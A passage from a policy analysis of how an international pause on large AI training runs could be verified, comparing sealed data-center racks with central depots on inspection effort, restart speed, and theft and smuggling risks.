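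For a stock of 10 million H100s, Shavit calculates that inspectors would need to sample about 77,000 chips a year to catch a run of roughly 10^25 operations and about 6,000 to catch one of 1.27 × 10^26. He then assumes that chips become three times as fast, which triples the sample needed for the smaller run to 232,000. If one inspector can check 1,000 chips a year, checking that sample would take 232 inspectors, fewer than the 280 the IAEA had in 2021.

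Checking idled racks should be quicker than Shavit's method, under which inspectors would average about five chips per working day because they have to read each chip's records and examine it for damage. An intact seal on a rack covers 72 accelerators, and inspectors don't need to know what a training run was for if no runs are allowed. But under Shavit's method, a chip used in a forbidden run keeps the evidence after the run ends, unlike an idled chip without the record-keeping software.

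Shavit would let owners who did not want foreign inspectors in their data centers send the sampled chips to a neutral inspection site, and he expects inspectors to work faster when the chips come to them. That is an argument for depots, although it applies to only a small share of the chips at any one time.

### What a visit costs

The yearly effort of inspecting idled racks, in inspector-days, is approximately

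*E* = *S* × *V* × (*k* × *t* + *n*/*r*)

where *S* is the number of sites, *V* the number of visits to each per year, *k* the number of inspectors on the team, *t* the days each spends on travel and on anything that does not depend on the number of racks, *n* the racks checked per visit, and *r* the racks that one inspector can check in a day.

Suppose two inspectors visit a sealed site every month. Each spends two days traveling and one day going through the door log, the breakers and the camera images, so *k* × *t* is six. If checking a rack's seal, panels and tray numbers takes 24 minutes, an inspector can check 20 racks in an eight-hour day, and 43 racks take about two inspector-days. The whole visit takes about eight inspector-days, with four spent traveling and only about two checking racks.

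These are assumptions, but nuclear inspections suggest that they are in the right range. Nuclear Engineering International reports that IAEA inspectors spent over 14,000 calendar days at nuclear sites in 2023 on more than 3,000 verification activities. That is between four and five days per activity, compared with just over four days on site for the visit above. Checking all 1,389 racks at 20 a day would take 69 inspector-days, just below the range for a complete inventory at a large nuclear facility. Baker quotes an IAEA publication according to which such an inventory can occupy up to ten inspectors for 7 to 14 days, or 70 to 140 inspector-days.

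The IAEA visits most places far less often than once a month. It reports carrying out about 3,000 activities in 2024 at more than 1,300 facilities and other locations, an average of little more than two per place. Monthly visits to 100 data centers would total 1,200 a year, which is 40% of the agency's 2024 total, for less than a tenth as many places.

US–Russian arms control relied on even fewer inspections. New START, which expired in February 2026, allowed each side 18 inspections a year, with up to ten inspectors on each. Even if every inspection had taken ten people a full week, each side would have needed only about 1,300 inspector-days a year. Baker explains that the two sides declared the number, type and location of their weapons, then checked the declarations with satellites and inspections that mostly involved simple measurements.

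A quota that small would not meet the detection goal for accelerators. If inspectors made 18 visits a year to different sites out of 100, a site that had lost 72 racks would have an 18% chance of being visited that year. Such odds were acceptable under New START because a militarily important violation would have involved many large missiles, and each side watched the other's bases by satellite. Satellites could not do the same for accelerators because they can't see an empty rack inside a building.

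The older treaties also provide a precedent for keeping inspectors at a site permanently. Under the INF Treaty and then START, up to 30 American monitors lived beside the missile plant at Votkinsk, in Russia, to watch what left through its gate. A full team would have spent almost 11,000 person-days a year there, nearly 80% of the time that IAEA inspectors now spend each year at all their sites combined.

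### How many sites there would be

The number of inspectors needed depends heavily on the number of sites, because travel takes up half of each visit. Nobody outside the companies and their governments knows how many sites there are. Epoch AI defines an AI data center as one or more neighboring buildings with a common operator or hardware owner, usually less than 10 kilometers apart. One site may therefore be a campus with several buildings, which an inspection team can cover in one trip.

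When Epoch AI launched its public database of large data centers, it had found 13 sites in the United States that held about 2.5 million H100-equivalents, an average of about 190,000 per site. This was about 15% of the roughly 15 million that manufacturers had delivered worldwide. Koopmanschap and Barten used a later world total of 20.2 million and also estimated that 15% was in facilities Epoch AI has located. The database does not give locations for the other 85%, about 17 million.

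Epoch AI has concentrated on sites big enough to confirm through satellite images, permits and company documents, so the remaining sites are not necessarily hidden. Epoch AI also calculates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. A government could get most of the addresses by asking these five companies, and it would have to do so before inspectors could draw a random sample.

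If all 20.2 million H100-equivalents were in sites as large as those 13, there would be about 105 sites. The real number must be much higher, since Epoch AI started with the biggest. If the unlocated 17 million were in sites of 20,000 H100-equivalents each, there would be about 860 more. A 2023 estimate that Koopmanschap and Barten cite puts the number of data centers above 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100s, at between 335 and 1,325. That estimate includes data centers that do no AI work, but it is out of date and probably missed many in China. The same researchers estimated that 10,000 to 30,000 data centers draw more than 0.1 megawatts.

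### When a depot starts to save work

The comparison below uses a stock of 10 million accelerators in 138,900 racks. This is equivalent to 25 million H100s, somewhat more than the world's total at the end of 2025. The racks are in 100 large sites in the first case, 1,000 sites of 139 racks each in the second, and five depots in the third. Inspectors cannot ignore the smaller sites in the second case, because 139 racks are enough for the forbidden run of 10^26 operations.

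Each arrangement must give inspectors a 90% chance of noticing within a month that 72 racks are missing, whether from one place or several. To do this, they must check about 4,370 racks a month wherever the racks are kept, which takes about 2,600 inspector-days a year. Staffing needs differ between arrangements because of travel and other fixed work. Each depot visit needs a larger team, estimated at five inspectors, but there are only five depots to visit.

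Removal needs far more supervision at the start than sealing. If one inspector stays with each crew, and a crew drains, packs and loads four racks a day, supervision takes a quarter of an inspector-day per rack. Checking the crates on arrival, at 40 a day, adds a little more. Sealing a rack in place takes a twentieth of an inspector-day if one inspector can seal 20 a day. Both arrangements need the same electronic count beforehand and roughly the same travel for the first visit, so the table leaves these out.

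| Inspector-days | 100 large sites, sealed | 1,000 smaller sites, sealed | Five depots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sealing or supervised removal | 6,900 | 6,900 | 38,200 |
| Each year of monthly visits | 9,800 | 74,600 | 3,500 |
| Total after one year | 16,800 | 81,600 | 41,700 |
| Total after three years | 36,400 | 230,800 | 48,800 |
| Total after five years | 56,100 | 380,100 | 55,800 |

Depots need more inspection effort than sealing in place at first, but less once the pause has lasted five years for the large sites or a little over five months for the smaller ones. The chips and the detection goal are the same in both cases, so the difference comes almost entirely from how many racks inspectors cover on each trip to a sealed site.

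By the same figures, removing a rack takes about 0.225 more inspector-days than sealing it, while each sealed site takes 72 inspector-days a year in travel and other fixed work. As a rule of thumb, moving a site's racks to an existing depot therefore saves inspector time overall after about *N*/320 years, where *N* is the number of racks. A site with 320 racks breaks even in one year. With 32 older H100s per rack, that site would hold about 10,000 chips, which happens to be the size above which Scher and colleagues would generally let chips stay where they are.

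The five-year figure for large sites is sensitive to several assumptions:

| Change to the comparison with 100 large sites | Break-even |
|---|---|
| None | 5 years |
| One inspector supervises two removal crews | 2.2 years |
| Each sealed site and depot needs four extra visits a year for alarms and repairs | 3.6 years |
| Two inspectors, one from each side, watch every crew | 10.5 years |
| Inspectors also supervise the racks' return and reinstallation | 10.5 years |

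Rival governments would probably both want to watch the removal, at least in the first months, and a supervised return is likely if the accelerators will run under new restrictions after the pause. If neither side trusted the other's inspectors or the depot's guards, each might also want its own people at every depot's gate. Staffing one post around the clock at each of five depots would take about 25 people and some 5,000 working days a year, which would use up most of the working days the depots save in travel. Saving inspection effort is therefore a weak reason to move racks out of large data centers unless the pause will be very long.

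Under a stricter goal, the choice between sealed sites and depots would have less effect on the number of inspectors needed. If inspectors had to notice within a month that a single rack was missing from any site, they would have to check 90% of the racks every month. That would take about 75,000 inspector-days a year under either arrangement, more than five times as many as IAEA inspectors spend in the field. Governments that wanted such a strict goal would have to rely mainly on equipment that reports by itself.

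### Finding the inspectors

Dividing the IAEA's 14,000 field days by the 280 inspectors in Shavit's figure gives 50 field days per inspector per year, though the two numbers come from different years. Inspectors spend the rest of their time on travel, training, planning and reports. Monthly visits to 100 large sealed sites would require about 5,000 days on site, excluding travel days as the IAEA's figure appears to do, and therefore about 100 inspectors. The 1,000 smaller sites would require about 530 inspectors, and the five depots about 60.

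The start of the pause is much harder to staff. Finishing the removal in 120 days, the deadline the MIRI draft sets for consolidation, would take around 440 inspectors every working day. Sealing the same racks by that deadline would take about 80. Removing the world's real stock, which is mostly in less crowded racks, would take even more people. Packing it would take 150,000 crew-days, and therefore 150,000 inspector-days if each crew has its own inspector. That is more than ten years of the IAEA's fieldwork.

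Lending inspectors from the IAEA would not fill such a gap. The Parliament Magazine's *Inside the IAEA, where the world's nuclear order is secured* puts the agency's staff at 2,500, most of whom are not inspectors. *The Agency's Programme and Budget 2026–2027* (2025) allots €171.4 million of the €436.1 million operating budget for 2026 to nuclear verification. Member states refused to raise the total even in line with inflation, although the agency expects its workload to keep growing.

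A new inspectorate would have more trouble finding trained staff than money. The IAEA's verification budget works out at about €12,000 per field day, including laboratories, satellite images and equipment. At that rate, inspecting 100 sealed sites would cost about €60 million a year. If there were ten million accelerators worth $43,000 each, an annual fee of $10 on each one would cover the cost. But money alone would not be enough to get several hundred trained people within a few weeks of a stop order. Governments could recruit data-center technicians, who already know the racks, and pair them with experienced inspectors, though many of the technicians would come from the companies under inspection.

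### What remote monitoring changes

If seals, cameras and heat sensors send their data to the inspectorate every day, inspectors can visit less often. The inspectorate then relies mainly on the equipment to meet the one-month limit, and uses visits to check that nobody has tampered with it or faked its data. According to the IAEA's budget, remote data transmission has played a critical role in sustaining the agency's inspections, and the agency plans to use more of it so that essential checks can continue through large emergencies.

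If inspectors visited four times a year instead of 12 and checked the same number of racks each time, the yearly effort would fall from 9,800 to 3,300 inspector-days for the 100 large sites and from 3,500 to 1,200 for the depots. Sealed sites would save more because they need more trips. If nothing else changed, the break-even point would move from five years to about 15.

However, some of the work only moves to an office, where analysts must investigate the openings, camera faults and missing signals that software cannot explain. If one analyst working ordinary hours can follow ten sites, 100 sites need ten analysts, or about 2,000 working days a year. One analyst could probably cover all five depots. Including these analysts brings the break-even point for the 100 sites back to eight years. For the 1,000 smaller sites, which would need 100 analysts, it is still less than nine months.

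Fewer visits also mean that a successful deception can last longer. If someone defeated both the electronic seal and the camera the day after a visit, inspectors on a fixed quarterly schedule would not return for three months, and 72 racks could finish the forbidden run before then. Random timing reduces this risk. With an average of four unannounced visits a year, an owner would face about a 28% chance of a visit in any given month, even if inspectors had left the day before. That is well short of 90%, so the governments would still rely on the equipment for most of their confidence.

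## How fast the chips can lawfully run again

When governments end a pause, inspectors check one last time that the accelerators are where they should be, and then the owners' technicians take over. How soon the chips run again depends largely on whether they are still in their racks or have to be trucked back from a depot and reinstalled.

### The steps of a restart

| Step | After sealing in place | After storage in a depot |
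|---|---|---|
| Release decision | Governments lift the stop order | The same, and they approve a destination |
| Unsealing or delivery | Inspectors check and remove the seals | Inspectors check the crates and trucks deliver them |
| Reinstallation | None | Crews position the racks and reconnect cables and hoses |
| Coolant and power checks | Needed | Needed |
| Network testing | Needed | Needed, and slower |
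| Replacement of failed parts | Needed | Needed, probably for more parts |
| First full-scale job | Needed | Needed |

Chips moved to a depot must be delivered and reinstalled before they can run again, while chips sealed in place need neither step. Network tests and repairs also take longer after a move, because technicians have unplugged every network cable and trucks have shaken the racks on the way to the depot and back.

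The release decision could take longer than all the other steps together, since the governments have to agree that the pause is over and settle what owners may do with the chips. The 14 days' notice that the MIRI draft sets for transfers would suit chips leaving a depot, and owners could use those two weeks to prepare the hall. The estimates below count time from the governments' decision.

### How long recent installations took

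The best-known fast installation is Colossus, which Elon Musk's company xAI built in Memphis, Tennessee. Musk said xAI had brought 100,000 H100s online in 122 days "from start to finish" (Fortune, September 2024). Nvidia said training began 19 days after the first rack arrived, though perhaps on only part of the cluster. Most of the 122 days therefore went to preparing the building, power and cooling. According to xAI's *Our gigafactory of compute*, the company then doubled the site to 200,000 GPUs in another 92 days, adding almost 1,100 a day.

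Most owners are slower. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Says AI Factory Deployment Could Take As Little As 14 Days* (2026) reports Nvidia's claim that a new design could cut deployment at a prepared site from six months to two weeks. Nvidia's partners would install and test the racks in containers at a factory, so workers on site would only have to connect power, cooling and the network. The two weeks are a forecast, since the first deliveries are due in early 2027. Six months is probably a better guide to ordinary practice. NVIDIA (2026) explains that a conventional installation needs specialized workers and that a delay in one step can hold up the steps that depend on it.

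A single rack takes much less time. Dell advertises preassembled racks that can run customers' work just over six hours after setup begins. At six hours per rack, one crew working around the clock would need 347 days to install the 1,389 racks of a site with 100,000 accelerators, and 20 crews would need a little over 17 days. The six-hour figure comes from the seller and applies to new racks, so it is useful only as a lower limit.

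### What fails at startup

Published fault figures mostly describe new machines rather than racks that have stood idle for years. They may overstate some problems, because early defects have already appeared in chips that ran before the pause, and understate others, such as dried-out coolant seals.

*From bare metal to a 70B model* (2024) describes how the AI developer Imbue set up 4,088 new H100s in 511 machines. About 10% of the machines failed to boot, mostly because of physical faults such as broken power supplies and missing wires. In about a quarter of all the machines, technicians had to reseat internal cables, presumably because people had knocked them loose while working on the GPUs. A designer's mistake had also split the network into eight parts that could not reach one another.

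Newer reports describe similar trouble. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) reports that engineers found badly seated cables on two clusters, and compute nodes listed in the wrong order in the communication software. The second fault could easily recur if movers put racks back in different positions. The *BlueLM-2.5-3B Technical Report* (2025) describes how engineers tracked down recurring faults and cut their cluster's daily hardware failure rate from 2% to 0.1%.

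Racks with 72 accelerators have an additional weakness in the copper wiring that joins the accelerators. *H100 vs GB200 NVL72 Training Benchmarks* (Patel and Nishball, 2025) reported in August 2025 that this wiring was still unreliable even after extensive testing, and that operators lacked good tools for finding the faults. The wiring can stay in the rack during a move but is still exposed to vibration. Operators have since gained experience with such racks. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), published in November 2026, each new or repaired node must pass a 2 to 2.5-hour stress test of its processors and connections, and clusters of the newer GB300 racks also undergo whole-rack tests.

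Even a careful test can miss a slow machine. *Guard* (2026) describes "grey nodes", which pass the usual checks but lag once a long training job begins. Because the accelerators in such a job repeatedly wait for one another, a few slow nodes can delay thousands of good ones.

Owners can save time by recording which GPUs had the most errors before the pause, so that technicians can leave them out of the first job. *Story of Two GPUs* (2025) calculates that excluding the worst GPUs for each type of error would lengthen the average time between errors from 67 node-hours to 190.

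### The first full-scale job

Very large jobs hit faults often. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) cites an estimate that a cluster of 100,000 GPUs would have a failure about every 30 minutes. It also recorded 17 failures in 55 days on 504 GPUs, which scales to one every 23 or 24 minutes at 100,000 GPUs. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (2026) reports a lower rate of 2.3 interruptions a day per 1,000 servers, from a job on about 32,000 GPUs. If each server held eight GPUs, a job on 100,000 would stop about every 50 minutes.

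Such a cluster can still be productive if the job restarts quickly. With 30 minutes between failures and ten minutes to recover from each, it would spend 75% of its time training. If recovery took two and a half hours, the share would be 17%.

A Microsoft Research team cut recovery time by roughly that much in 2025, on a cluster of about 2,000 accelerators of a new type. According to *SIGMA* (2025), the average recovery took two and a half hours in March, when operators did everything by hand, and about ten minutes in July. In the first month 86% of the cluster's capacity was available, but only 12% did useful work. The share doing useful work rose to 85% in the second month. Owners restarting familiar chips should do better, provided they still have the staff and software they had before the pause.

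### An example with 100,000 accelerators

The following estimate is for 1,389 racks of 72 accelerators each, drained of coolant whether they were sealed in place or moved to depots. It covers the time until a stable job is running across the whole site. The old hall is assumed to be ready, with its power and cooling intact.

| Assumption | Low estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Inspectors, each checking 20 racks a day | 20 | 5 |
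| Reinstallation | 20 crews, 4 racks a day each | 10 crews, 2 racks a day each |
| Coolant and power checks | 20 crews, 10 racks a day each | 10 crews, 5 racks a day each |
| Network cables needing attention after a move | 1% | 5% |
| Failed trays after sealing | 2% | 5% |
| Failed trays after storage and transport | 5% | 10% |

Testing the nodes one hall at a time, at two and a half hours for each of the 14 halls, takes 35 hours. A network test of up to 24 hours, the longest Imbue ran on new nodes, brings the total to about three days. The high estimate allows two weeks for repeated tests. If technicians can fix 400 cables a day, repairing bad connections after a move adds three days in the low estimate and 13 in the high one.

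The first job can start before every failed tray is repaired. Nvidia recommends running 64 of a rack's 72 accelerators and keeping eight in reserve, according to Semiconductor Engineering's *Data Centers Need High Reliability Semiconductors*. A rack can therefore lose two of its 18 trays and still take part. If 10% of all trays fail at random, 2,500 are faulty, but technicians have to repair only about 556 to give every rack 16 working trays. At 5% the number is about 98, and at 2% it is eight. The estimate assumes 40 repairs a day. If faults cluster in a few racks, more repairs will be urgent.

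| Days for each step | Sealed, low | Sealed, high | Depot, low | Depot, high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Check and unseal racks or crates | 4 | 14 | 4 | 14 |
| Reinstall racks | 0 | 0 | 18 | 70 |
| Refill coolant and check power | 7 | 28 | 7 | 28 |
| Test the network | 3 | 14 | 6 | 27 |
| Replace failed trays | 1 | 3 | 3 | 14 |
| Get a full-scale job running steadily | 2 | 14 | 2 | 14 |
| Total, one step after another | 17 | 73 | 40 | 167 |
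| Total, with crews working hall by hall | 13 | 60 | 30 | 128 |

Trucks deliver racks as fast as crews can install them, so the table has no separate row for delivery. In the last row, crews start on one hall while others finish the previous step elsewhere, but the network tests, repairs and first job begin only when every hall is ready.

Returning chips from a depot takes a little over twice as long as unsealing them. The high depot estimate, 128 days, is slightly longer than xAI needed to equip Colossus from scratch, so it allows for substantial delays. The low estimate is 30 days, compared with the 19 days between the first rack's arrival at Colossus and the start of training.

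Owners who want to run existing models can begin much sooner, because they do not need the whole site to work as one machine. Even at the slow pace, crews would power up the first hall after three days if its racks were sealed in place, or eight if they came from a depot. Removal therefore delays a large training run by weeks or months, but the first service to users by only a few days.

### When every site restarts together

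One site can hire 20 crews, but if 100 sites of this size restart at once, they may not find the 2,000 they would need. Suppose they share 500 trained crews. The figures below count only reinstallation and the coolant and power checks.

| Arrangement | Crew-days for 100 sites | Time with 500 crews |
|---|---|---|
| Sealing in place | 13,900 to 27,800 | 28 to 56 days |
| Depot | 48,600 to 97,200 | 97 to 194 days |

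The last site to finish would then have to test its network and replace failed trays. Owners would also compete for the same spare parts, and manufacturers may have stopped making some of them during a long pause.

Loading bays could be as scarce as crews. If a truck with ten racks takes two hours to unload, a site with two bays and a forklift at each can receive 80 racks in an eight-hour day, which matches the low estimate. A site with one bay would need 35 days instead of 18. Five depots holding all 138,900 racks, with ten bays each and two hours per truck, would need 69 days to load them. More trucks would not help unless the depots also had more bays, longer shifts or more lifting gear.

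Chips sealed in place don't have to be trucked back, but they still need electricity to run again. SemiAnalysis estimated in 2024 that 100,000 H100s need more than 150 megawatts of data center capacity, so 100 sites of that size would need over 15 gigawatts. Grid operators would want the load to return in steps, particularly if they had closed power stations or promised the capacity to others. Imbue found that restarting many machines at once could overwhelm the network management software, so data center operators also have to stagger the restart within each site.

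### If the old hall is no longer available

An empty data hall is expensive to keep, and its power connection is valuable. Once the racks have gone to a depot, the landlord might let the hall to a company that runs ordinary servers, or the electricity company might give the connection to a factory. If the racks are sealed in place, their owner has to keep paying for the space, but nobody else can move in.

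A refit could also make the hall unsuitable. *NVIDIA Pushes the AI Factory From Rack to Asset Class* (Vincent, 2026) describes Nvidia's plans to distribute power at 800 volts of direct current. If an owner rewired a hall for such equipment, older racks might need converters or a separate supply. New cooling pipes could cause similar difficulties.

If the hall is gone, the estimate of 30 to 128 days no longer applies. Based on Nvidia's figure for conventional deployment, the owner might need about six months to install the racks at another prepared site, and longer if no such site exists. xAI built Colossus in four months after being told to expect 24, but few owners could repeat that while everyone else was trying to do the same.

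Stored chips might not return to their original building even if it were available. Governments may restrict them to monitored facilities, as both the MIRI draft and Plan A propose. Owners may also prefer to use a limited power supply for newer chips. An H100 draws 700 watts and the newer GB200 chip draws 1,200, according to Patel and Nishball. If the newer chip is 2.5 times as fast, it does about 46% more work per watt. After a pause of several years, owners might recycle some old racks without running them again.

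A custodian that promises a restart by a deadline must therefore keep a building available as well as the chips. The agreement could require owners to keep a hall and its power connection in reserve, with governments sharing the cost. Otherwise, owners would need to name a new site several months before release, so that technicians could measure the floor, test the cooling and plan the cabling while the racks were still in storage.

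### The dispute over speed

Owners have a financial reason to want a short delay. Assuming each accelerator would earn $3 an hour after the pause, a site with 100,000 of them would lose $7.2 million for every day of delay. By the hall-by-hall estimates, using a depot instead of seals would cost $122 million to $490 million in lost income. Owners who expected such a loss would resist the stop order harder, and some might be tempted to hide chips.

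People who fear a sudden rush when the pause ends see some value in the same delay. Recent accelerators at a site of this size could complete a training run of 10^27 operations in about 47 days. But research may continue while the chips are off. If the computing power needed for a given capability halved every year, then after a three-year pause the same chips could reach the same capability in about six days. Companies racing to catch up could then make several years' worth of progress in the first months after release.

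Slow logistics are a poor way to prevent that. They delay hospitals and weather forecasters as much as the developers of the largest models, and they favor whoever has hired the most crews. They could also favor one country. If its racks were ready after 13 days and its rival's after 128, it would have a 115-day lead, long enough for two runs of 10^27 operations at a single site. Each government would have reason to distrust an arrangement that gave the other such a lead.

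Unlike a written schedule, the delay in returning chips from a depot does not depend on anyone keeping a promise. This advantage matters mainly for an unlawful restart, because the parties can choose the pace of a lawful one themselves.

### Releasing the chips in stages

One answer to the dispute is to release the accelerators in stages. The governments could free a quarter of each side's computing power, measured in H100-equivalents, and then another quarter every two months. Owners would get some income immediately, and nobody could restart at full capacity.

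In the example, an owner who used each quarter of the chips as soon as it arrived would complete a run of 10^27 operations after about four months instead of 47 days. The first quarter alone could complete a run of 10^26 operations in 19 days. An owner with several sites could go faster by linking them. Staged release therefore slows a rush, but preventing one would also require a limit on the size of training runs.

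It would also ease the shortage of crews. Five hundred crews would need one to two weeks for a quarter of the racks at all 100 sites if the racks had been sealed in place, or 24 to 49 days if they came from depots. Both fit within a two-month interval, though 49 days would leave little time for testing. Technicians could use what they learned from the first racks to order parts for the rest.

Staged release from a sealed site works best by whole halls. An owner could open three or four of the 14 halls at a time while the others stayed locked and dark. If inspectors released scattered racks instead, technicians would work every day beside racks still under seal, and the cameras would be much less useful. Depots make this separation easier because chips awaiting release are in another building.

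The parties would still have to decide what happens if they disagree when a release date arrives. If every stage needs approval, one government can keep the other's chips off indefinitely by refusing. Automatic release would prevent this, but then nobody could stop the process if inspectors found chips missing. A compromise would be to let each stage proceed on schedule unless the inspectorate reported a specific violation, and to limit how long it could delay the stage while it investigated. Owners could then plan hiring and power contracts around the dates, and the governments would have several chances to stop before all the chips were running.

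## Theft, smuggling and substitution

A working rack is too heavy to steal easily, but its parts are not. The figures below use the same chip prices as before and count only the value of the accelerators.

| Item | Weight | Value of the accelerators | Value per kilogram |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rack with 72 B300s | 1,360 kg | $3.1 million | $2,300 |
| Server with eight H100s | 130 kg | $250,000 | $1,900 |
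| Packed tray with four B300s | 40 kg | $172,000 | $4,300 |
| One H100 on a plug-in card | 1.2 kg | $31,000 | $26,000 |
| A new smartphone, for comparison | 0.2 kg | $1,000 | $5,000 |

A tray is worth almost as much per kilogram as a load of phones, but it is harder to sell. It needs the power supply, liquid cooling and switches of a matching rack, so few buyers could use it fully. An air-cooled server with eight H100s, by contrast, will run in almost any data center with enough power.

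Smuggled chips already have buyers. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) notes that they may sell in China for 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price, and that selling them there is legal. In 2024, *Wall Street Journal* reporters counted more than 70 distributors of such chips. A worldwide pause would drive away law-abiding customers, but the remaining buyers might pay more because computing power would be scarce.

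Even a small theft could matter if a dangerous model already existed. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, notes that a frontier model may need 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs to train but only a few to run. He puts the weights of the largest open models at about one terabyte. Eight B300s have more than twice that much memory, so two stolen trays might be enough to run such a model.

Four groups of people might take accelerators. The ratings below are judgments made on the assumption that guards and inspectors are doing their jobs.

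| Who | Sealed hall | On the road | Depot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside thieves | Medium: many buildings to guard, but heavy racks | High: up to $31 million of accelerators per truck | Low: few entrances and full-time guards |
| Staff | Medium: technicians know how to remove a tray | High: temporary crews handle loose equipment | Medium: fewer people, but each can reach more chips |
| Owners | High: they control the building and can run chips where they stand | Medium: they can swap parts before loading | Low, unless the keeper helps |
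| Smuggling networks | Medium: they need help from inside | High: false papers can redirect a load | Medium: one corrupt keeper could release a large stock |

### Burglars and hijackers

In December 2017 and January 2018, burglars stole about 600 Bitcoin-mining computers from data centers in Iceland. The Associated Press put their value at almost $2 million and reported that police had arrested 11 people, including a security guard. The police had not found the computers, so they asked electricians and internet providers to report unusual requests for power. A hall with 7,200 B300s would hold accelerators worth about $310 million, over 150 times the value of the stolen computers.

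Trucks are easier targets than buildings. CargoNet, a service that collects theft reports in the United States and Canada, put cargo losses in 2025 at nearly $725 million, 60% more than in 2024. The number of incidents hardly changed, but thieves chose more valuable loads, and the average theft was worth about $274,000. These figures cover all goods, though electronics are a regular target.

A truckload of ten racks of B300s would be worth more than 100 times that average theft. Losing 24 such trucks would cost more than all the cargo theft CargoNet recorded in 2025. Thieves who could power and cool the ten racks could also use them to complete a training run of 10^25 operations in about 65 days.

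An armed escort would deter most hijackers, but some thieves pose as the carrier and collect the load. The inspector at the loading dock should therefore check the driver's identity with the carrier before the truck leaves. CSIS's *Mapping the Chip Smuggling Pipeline and Improving Export Control Compliance* proposes that chip sellers use only preapproved logistics companies, tag shipments at the point of sale and replace paper freight documents with digital ones. A custodian could adopt all three measures for moves to a depot. US authorities have already hidden trackers in chip shipments they thought likely to end up in China, according to a Reuters report cited in Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025).

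The risk of theft in transit lasts only as long as the move, whereas a sealed hall needs protection throughout the pause. For a short pause, leaving the racks in place avoids transport, when the chips are most exposed. Over several years, a hundred halls give burglars many more chances than five depots, and owners with no income from their chips may be tempted to cut back on guards.

### When the guards left in Iraq

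Al Qaqaa, a large military complex south of Baghdad, shows what can happen to sealed goods when nobody is guarding them. The IAEA had sealed bunkers there that contained HMX, an explosive that can help set off a nuclear weapon. Inspectors found the seals intact in March 2003, shortly before the American-led invasion. In October 2004, Iraq's interim government told the agency that looters had taken about 340 tonnes of HMX and two other explosives after April 9, 2003.

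American officials suggested that Iraqi forces might have moved some of the explosives before the invasion. But on April 18 a television crew traveling with US troops filmed barrels of explosives in bunkers there, along with what appeared to be an IAEA seal. The troops then moved on without leaving a guard. ABC News later reported that IAEA inspectors had noticed that someone could enter the bunkers without touching the door seals by removing ventilation slats from the sides. The perforated doors and side panels of a rack present the same problem.

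The IAEA had also sealed about 500 tonnes of natural uranium and 1.8 tonnes of low-enriched uranium in stores near Tuwaitha, Iraq's main nuclear research center. After the Iraqi guards fled in April 2003, local people broke in, tipped uranium out of some of the barrels and took the barrels home to hold water. US forces bought many of them back for $3 each. When IAEA inspectors returned in June, they recovered most of the spilled material and estimated that at least 10 kilograms of uranium compounds might have been dispersed.

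The looters wanted the barrels rather than the uranium in them, so little uranium went missing. Looters at an AI data center would more likely want the computers, which are obviously valuable. They might also break many of them, which would at least keep those chips from running elsewhere.

If public order collapsed, a depot would be easier to loot than a data hall, because its stock is already crated and near a loading dock, but it would also be easier for a small military force to protect. In 2003, the invading forces knew about both Iraqi sites but had not assigned enough troops to hold them. Governments that rely on depots would need to decide in advance who would defend each one if its guards left.

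### Guards, technicians and drivers

Staff have to pass the same cameras and door searches as everyone else, but they know where those are and when colleagues are paying attention. If each sealed site with 100,000 accelerators had 20 guards and 20 technicians, a hundred sites would give about 4,000 people regular access. Five depots with 35 staff each would employ only 175 people, whom a custodian could vet much more thoroughly.

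However, each of those 175 people could do more damage. In the earlier example with ten million accelerators, each depot holds about two million, worth $86 billion at B300 prices. A corrupt night shift could therefore reach 20 times as many chips as one at a sealed site. Separate compartments, each with its own keys and staff, would reduce that risk.

Removal would bring in many more people. If each site needs ten crews of five and ten drivers, about 6,000 people would handle accelerators across the 100 sites, many of them for only a few weeks. A custodian in a hurry could not investigate all their finances, but it could have an inspector watch each crew and rotate the members so that nobody had long to plan a theft with the same colleagues. Technicians at sealed sites are a more lasting worry, because many may lose their jobs in a pause and would leave knowing exactly how to remove a tray.

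### How many chips smugglers have moved

Most of the evidence on illegal trade in accelerators comes from export controls. Since October 2022, the United States has required a license to export the most advanced AI chips to China, but smugglers have evaded the rule. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), a working paper by Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist for the Washington think tank CNAS, argues that the chips' performance, supply and mature software gave Chinese buyers a strong incentive to smuggle them.

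CNAS's *New Paper Warns AI Chip Smuggling to China* (2025) puts the number of AI chips smuggled to China in 2024 at between 10,000 and several hundred thousand, with a median estimate of about 140,000. The wide range is reasonable because the model multiplies an uncertain number of sellers by an uncertain sales volume per seller.

Epoch AI extended the estimate through 2025 and reached a median of 660,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median is about 3% of the world's stock and roughly a third of China's. Epoch AI combined two estimates. The first used reported diversions outside China, adjusted for false allegations and undetected cases, and gave a median of 530,000. The second used estimated sales by dealers inside China and gave 700,000. Their agreement supports the result but does not confirm it, because both probably count some of the same chips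 and rely on some of the same news reports.

The largest uncertainty is how much smuggling goes undetected. Epoch AI assumed that investigators and journalists had found about 25% of the diverted computing power, partly by analogy with tax evasion. If a custodian also detected only 25% of what was stolen, even a bond of three times a chip's price would be too small to deter theft. A custodian with seals and regular access should do much better than officials trying to trace chips through resellers in several countries.

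Trade records offer investigators an independent way to spot possible smuggling without visiting warehouses. Juniewicz, in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Customs records can contain errors, but a gap this large is worth investigating.

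The known cases on Epoch AI's list range from six A100s that a student brought into China to about 80,000 chips in the Supermicro case described below. In 2025, prosecutors in Florida charged four people with conspiring to export Nvidia GPUs (Department of Justice, *U.S. Citizens and Chinese Nationals Arrested for Exporting Artificial Intelligence Technology*). In March 2026, the Department of Justice accused three others of trying to buy millions of dollars' worth of chips for shipment through Thailand (*Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged*). *Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026) traces further routes through university purchases and Southeast Asian trading companies.

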